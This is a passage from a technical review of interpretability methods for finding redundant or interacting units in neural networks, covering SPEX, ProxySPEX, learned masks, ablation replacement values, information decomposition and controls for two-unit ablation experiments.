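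*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses aliasing deliberately. It combines all possible interactions into a few hundred sums and assumes that only a few interactions are strong. It then repeats the design with selected units switched to the opposite state. If a sum contains just one strong interaction, the sum's sign changes across the repeats in a pattern that identifies the interacting units. The switching patterns come from an error-correcting code, of the kind used to recover messages from noisy transmissions. Using three different designs makes it less likely that two strong interactions stay mixed together.

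For 100 units, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five units. Testing all 4,950 pairs directly would take fewer runs, but there are 75 million sets of five. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on parts of the input, such as words, rather than parts of a model. It predicted outputs for removals it had not seen up to 20% more faithfully than methods that ignore interactions. They warn that it can fail if strong interactions are not rare.

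### ProxySPEX on attention heads

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX because it also assumes that when several units interact strongly, smaller subsets of those units have strong effects too. It removes random sets of units, fits a large collection of decision trees to the results, and extracts the interactions from the trees. When the units were parts of the input, its predictions were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of linear models.

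Butler and colleagues also applied it to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using multiple-choice questions on American history. They studied three groups of 96 heads, from the first, middle and last three layers. For each group they tested 5,000 random joint removals on 120 questions, which took about two and a half hours, and used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, models pruned this way were more accurate than models pruned with a linear fit or with the best of 5,000 random choices. The advantage was consistent across the pruning levels they tried, but with only 111 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of almost five percentage points. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) add in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that this pruning can even improve performance on the task, which is another sign that removing more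 units sometimes helps.

Heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently. Interactions mattered more in the later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. But part of the same-layer effect may come from the ablation method. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up that layer's remaining output in proportion to the number removed. In a layer with two heads that each contribute ½, removing one would double the other's contribution to 1, so an additive pair would look perfectly redundant. With 32 heads per layer, removing one head distorts the result much less, though random removals take out about half of them. The increase with depth is harder to explain this way, because they applied the same scaling in every layer.

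The assumption of hierarchy suits simple redundancy fairly well. Three interchangeable units have no single or pairwise effects when the experimenter removes them from the intact model, but they have both on average when she also removes other units at random. Larger redundant sets are harder to detect this way. If any one of ten heads is enough, an experiment that removes each head with probability one half removes all ten in only one run in 1,024, or about five of 5,000 runs. Group search could still find these heads, as long as removing more units never improves performance.

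### Learned masks

Researchers can give each unit a gate between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) and adjust all the gates by gradient descent, instead of testing chosen combinations. The resulting *learned mask* depends on the objective. A mask trained to keep as few units as possible while preserving the behaviour will keep one member of an OR pair, while a mask trained to remove as few units as possible while making the behaviour fail has to remove both.

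*Causal Head Gating* (2025) fits each head's gate twice, once with a small push towards 1 and once with a small push towards 0. It classifies a head as helpful if its gate stays near 1 both times, harmful if it stays near 0 both times, and irrelevant if it follows the push. If two heads are redundant, the push towards 1 should keep both, while the push towards 0 should keep only one, so the method would label one helpful and the other irrelevant. Repeating the fit from different starting values may swap their labels, which would be a reason to remove both heads together.

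*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) combines three objectives to find every part of the model that a task uses. The circuit should reproduce the model's answers on its own, it should be small, and the rest of the model should do no better than guess once the circuit is removed. The last objective uses the completeness measure described earlier as a training target, so it pushes both members of an OR pair into the circuit. For a question with two possible answers, the loss on this objective is 2.31 if the rest of the model is 99% confident in one answer, and 0.69 if it guesses evenly.

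This combination can still miss a redundant unit when both channels depend on a shared part. The two cellar pumps, for example, run off one power cable. A circuit made of the cable and pump A keeps the floor dry, and the rest of the system is pump B, which does nothing without power. The circuit therefore meets all three objectives without pump B, and adding pump B would only make it larger.

The stricter completeness test of Wang and colleagues would reveal that the circuit omits pump B, because removing pump A breaks the circuit but not the whole system. They sampled subsets of the circuit because checking every subset is infeasible. A learned mask could use the same idea. Training would remove random parts of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model, and penalise any difference between the two. This objective would favour including pump B, although random removals would again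 rarely test large redundant sets.

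## What else can look like redundancy, and which controls exclude it

The candidates from a search are pairs or groups of units whose joint removal does more damage than their separate removals do in total. Redundancy produces this excess, but it can also appear when the units can't replace each other, because of the performance measure, the size of the disturbance, the replacement value or the way the experimenter averages over prompts. Dividing the network into different units can also change the result.

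### Answers that flip

Suppose that 21 heads each add 0.2 to a logit difference and the rest of the network contributes −1.2. The total is 3.0, so the model answers correctly. Removing one head lowers it to 2.8, and removing all 21 lowers it to −1.2, which flips the answer. If damage is counted in flipped answers, removing any one head does 0 damage and removing all 21 does 1. Measured in logit difference, the damage is 0.2 for each head and 4.2 for all 21 together, so the contributions add.

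Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, report a result of this kind from models that take both images and text. They showed the models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. They kept only the pictures for which a model correctly named both the usual colour and the colour shown when asked for each. In Qwen-VL 7B, zero-ablating 21 heads that promote the remembered colour changed 68.4% of the answers from the usual colour to the colour in the picture. In 85.5% of the flipped examples, none of the 21 heads flipped the answer when ablated alone.

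Lietzow and colleagues offer the 85.5% as a measure of redundancy, but the flips don't require any head to compensate for another. Removing a single head lowered the margin of the remembered colour by 0.2 to 1.7. Even if each of the 21 heads accounted for only 0.2, their separate effects would add up to 4.2. Measuring how much the margin falls when all 21 are removed together would show whether any head does compensate.

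In PaliGemma 3B, ablating a group of eight heads flipped 95.9% of the answers. Only 35.3% of those flips could not be produced by ablating a single head, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the amount of redundancy depends on the architecture, but additive contributions could produce the same contrast if they were more uneven in PaliGemma. For example, if the margin is 3, ablating a head that contributes 3.5 flips the answer regardless of how the other heads behave.

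### Larger disturbances

Removing two units usually changes the residual stream more than removing one, and later layers may tolerate a small change but not a large one. Suppose these layers work normally until the stream has moved 1.2 from its intact value, and performance then falls by the distance beyond 1.2. Suppose also that two heads are irrelevant to the task, and that ablating each one moves the stream by 1, in a direction perpendicular to the other's. Ablating either head alone is harmless. Ablating both moves the stream by √2 ≈ 1.41 and lowers performance by 0.21, although neither head had a function for the other to take over.

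The final normalisation step can produce the same pattern. Suppose two heads write only in a direction that the output matrix ignores. The rest of the stream has a component of −3 in that direction, and each head adds 2. The stream's component in all other directions has length √8, and the logit difference is 9 divided by the length of the whole stream.

| | Value in the ignored direction | Length of the stream | Logit difference |
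|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Either one off | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Both off | −3 | 4.12 | 2.18 |

Neither head favours any answer, but the interaction is +0.82. Holding the divisor at its intact value in every run would remove this interaction. The precaution is worth taking because Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offset a substantial part of a head's direct effect. Counting flips would also avoid the error, since rescaling all the logits together doesn't change the top answer, but it would bring back the threshold problem.

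Lietzow and colleagues have some evidence that their ablation didn't simply disrupt the model generally. Removing the same 21 heads from Qwen-VL 7B changed only 2.4% of its answers about the colour shown in the picture.

### Replacement values

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value does damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the prompt. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts the network into a state it never encountered in training. When an experimenter replaces two units, the values can conflict with each other as well as with the prompt, so replacing both may cause more spoofing damage than the sum from replacing each alone.

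Zero ablation can make two units look perfectly redundant when they carry no information about the prompt. Suppose two units each output 5 on every prompt, and a later unit works as long as their sum is at least 4. Setting one to zero leaves a sum of 5, which is enough, but setting both to zero stops the later unit. Mean ablation changes nothing, because each unit's average is also 5. The two units are interchangeable only as sources of a constant.

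The constant used in optimal ablation does the least damage of any constant. Values drawn at random, independently of the prompt, can't do less damage on average, because their average damage is an average over constants. This is why Li and Janson attribute the excess damage under other methods to spoofing, though some spoofing may remain even with the optimal constant. The choice of method also changes which units look important. On indirect object identification, Li and Janson ranked units by damage under each method and compared the rankings with one obtained by resampling from the same sentence with other names. The correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

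The best constant to replace a unit with depends on which other units the experimenter removes. Suppose two units carry the same bit, which is 1 on 80% of prompts, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. When only one unit is removed, the best constant is 0, because the other unit then keeps the output correct on every prompt. If the experimenter removes both units and keeps the constants at 0, the output is wrong on 80% of prompts. Refitting the constants to 1 reduces this to 20%. The interaction is therefore 0.8 with the old constants and 0.2 with the new ones.

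Refitting the constants for a joint removal never increases the damage, so reusing constants fitted to single removals can only inflate the interaction. But a small interaction after refitting doesn't rule out redundancy. The pair in this example is completely redundant, and the damage is small only because guessing 1 is usually right. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* acknowledges that refitting for every candidate circuit is impractical in a search like ACDC. Refitting is more realistic as a check on a few selected pairs.

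### The choice of unit

Suppose a network detects a landmark once and writes 1 to two neurons, n₁ and n₂. The next layer computes min(1, n₁ + n₂). Either neuron is enough, so an experimenter who ablates neurons finds a redundant pair. Another experimenter might describe the same activity by the neurons' sum, 2, and their difference, 0. Ablating the sum stops the behaviour and ablating the difference has no effect, so she finds one essential unit and one idle one.

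Ablating single neurons can also miss redundancy that exists. Suppose the network detects the landmark by two separate computations, p and q, each equal to 1, but one neuron carries p + q and the other p − q. The next layer computes min(1, p + q). Ablating the first neuron stops the behaviour and ablating the second has no effect, although either computation alone would be enough to produce the behaviour.

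The choice of units depends on the purpose. Neurons are suitable units for someone who plans to prune neurons. But two neurons fed by a single detector count as only one way of recognising a landmark, if the aim is to count how many separate ways the model has. Ablating the detector would reveal this, because it silences both neurons.

Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, describe a similar ambiguity in neuroscience. A review called a neuron's four inputs redundant when each was strong enough to make it fire alone, and "degenerate" when they were weaker and only certain combinations could make the same neuron fire. "Degenerate" is a term for different elements that can produce the same result. Paclet and Duprat point out that only the connection strengths differ between the two cases, so the labels depend on whether a connection counts as part of the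 unit.

### Averages over prompts

Suppose the model needs unit A on 40% of prompts and unit B on a different 40%. Removing A leaves 60% of the answers correct, and so does removing B. Removing both leaves 20%. The median damage is 0 for each single removal and 1 for the joint removal, as in a perfectly redundant pair, yet neither unit compensates for the other on any prompt. The mean damages are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which correctly give an interaction of 0.

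Means have a different weakness. If two units are redundant on half the prompts and in series on the other half, their interactions of +1 and −1 average to 0. Measuring all four cells on each prompt avoids both errors.

A result on one prompt doesn't show what the units would do on other prompts. Paclet and Duprat argue that one context can't distinguish interchangeable elements from elements whose functions merely overlap. They cite an experiment on two circuits in the crab's digestive system that behaved alike under normal conditions and under one disturbance, but differently under another.

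### Shared information

Some researchers look for redundancy in the activity of the intact model, using *mutual information*. This is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, used a method that divides the information two units, Y1 and Y2, carry about a target T:

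I(T;Y1) = R + U1

I(T;Y2) = R + U2

I(T;Y1,Y2) = R + U1 + U2 + S

R is *redundant* information, which either unit provides alone. U1 and U2 are each *unique* to one unit, and S is *synergistic* information, which only the two units together provide. The decomposition therefore needs at least two sources.

An experimenter can estimate the three quantities on the left, but there are four unknowns on the right, so she needs a further rule. One common choice is the minimum rule,

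R = min{I(T;Y1), I(T;Y2)}.

This counts all the information in the less informative unit as redundant, whether or not the other unit carries the same information. The table gives four cases, in bits. Another common measure, "sum minus whole", adds the information each unit carries separately and subtracts the information they carry jointly.

| What the units carry about the target | Y1 alone | Y2 alone | Both | R by the minimum rule | Sum minus whole |
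|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two independent bits, both in the target | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One shared bit, plus one input each to an XOR | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One input each to an XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the second row, neither unit can replace the other, but the minimum rule gives one bit of redundancy. The sum-minus-whole measure gets this row right. In the third row it gives 0 although the units share a bit, because, as Paclet and Duprat explain, it measures redundancy minus synergy. The two middle rows have identical information values, so no score computed from those values alone can distinguish them.

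Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, found the same problem in three trained image classifiers. They used the minimum rule to calculate each filter's redundancy with others in its layer. The target was the margin of the correct class over its strongest rival. The redundancy scores correlated at 0.990 with the filters' own information about the target, but only at about 0.05 with their overlap with the rest of the layer. A more elaborate decomposition didn't solve this. Its shared information still correlated with the filters' own information about the target (0.81 to 0.88), and its correlation with overlap was weakly negative in the two networks for which they report it.

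They also removed 2,720 filters one at a time. When this did noticeable damage, they reconstructed the missing filter's output from eight others in its layer. The reconstruction helped in 84.3% of cases and reversed a median of 68.7% of the damage. Among filters that were similarly informative about the target, better reconstruction modestly predicted greater recovery (a correlation of 0.218). How informative a filter was about the target didn't predict recovery. This is good evidence that other filters contained the missing information. But the experimenters supplied the reconstruction, and removing the filter did damage because the network didn't make full use of those other filters by itself.

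Lesion experiments don't validate the information measures as tests of redundancy. Proca and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons to copy one of two inputs or to compute XOR. They scored each neuron by its average synergy with the others in its layer, then removed neurons in order of that score. Removing the most synergistic neurons first did more damage than removing the least synergistic first, especially for XOR. Dropout raised measured redundancy and let the networks lose more of the low-synergy neurons without harm.

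However, the main figures in the 2022 preprint by Proca and colleagues use the minimum rule, under which synergy is the joint information minus the larger of the two separate amounts. A dead neuron adds nothing to any pair, so its synergy is zero and it ranks at the bottom with the duplicates. In the table's second row, two neurons with independent information get a synergy of 1, although each is informative without the other. The result may therefore mean only that neurons with information of their own matter more than dead or duplicated ones.

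The same doubt applies to larger models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) added noise to the weights of selected attention heads and tested the language models on mathematics problems. Noise in the most synergistic quarter of heads did more damage than noise in random heads, and noise in the most redundant heads did the least. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes such redundant codes as degrading gracefully. Idle heads would also tolerate noise, so this result can't establish redundancy without a test that removes the heads together.

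### Controls for a two-channel experiment

The random heads in that study are a useful control, but a test of redundancy needs a closer match. For each candidate pair, the experimenter should draw random pairs from the same layers whose separate removals do similar damage and move the residual stream by similar amounts. If the random pairs have equally large interactions, the size of the disturbance is a sufficient explanation.

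The measure should be continuous, such as the logit difference. It should also keep the sign of each effect and use a fixed scale, unlike the Geneformer ratios. A second analysis should hold the normalisation divisor at its value in the intact model.

The experimenter should repeat all four cells with zero, mean and resample ablation, and with optimal constants refitted for each set of removed units, to see how much the result depends on the replacement values. An interaction found only with zero ablation may come from a missing constant. The experimenter should also publish the results for each prompt, and the share of prompts on which removing either unit alone is harmless but removing both is harmful.

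Finally, the researcher should choose the pair on one set of prompts and measure its interaction on another. Even if none of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small interacted and the measurements contained only independent, normally distributed noise, the largest measured interaction would be nearly four standard errors above zero. Measuring the chosen pair on new prompts removes this selection bias, and using a different kind of prompt also tests how widely the redundancy holds.

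Lietzow and colleagues repeated their selection of heads on four-fifths of the examples at a time and recovered exactly the same group in 19 of 25 runs across five models. They also repeated the whole procedure on pictures with other oddities, such as a snowplough clearing sand. In Qwen-VL 7B, this selected 19 of the original 21 heads, and ablating the newly selected group flipped 48.5% of 33 answers. They chose and tested that group on the same pictures, so a stricter test would ablate the original 21 heads on the new pictures, singly and together, and compare the losses in margin.
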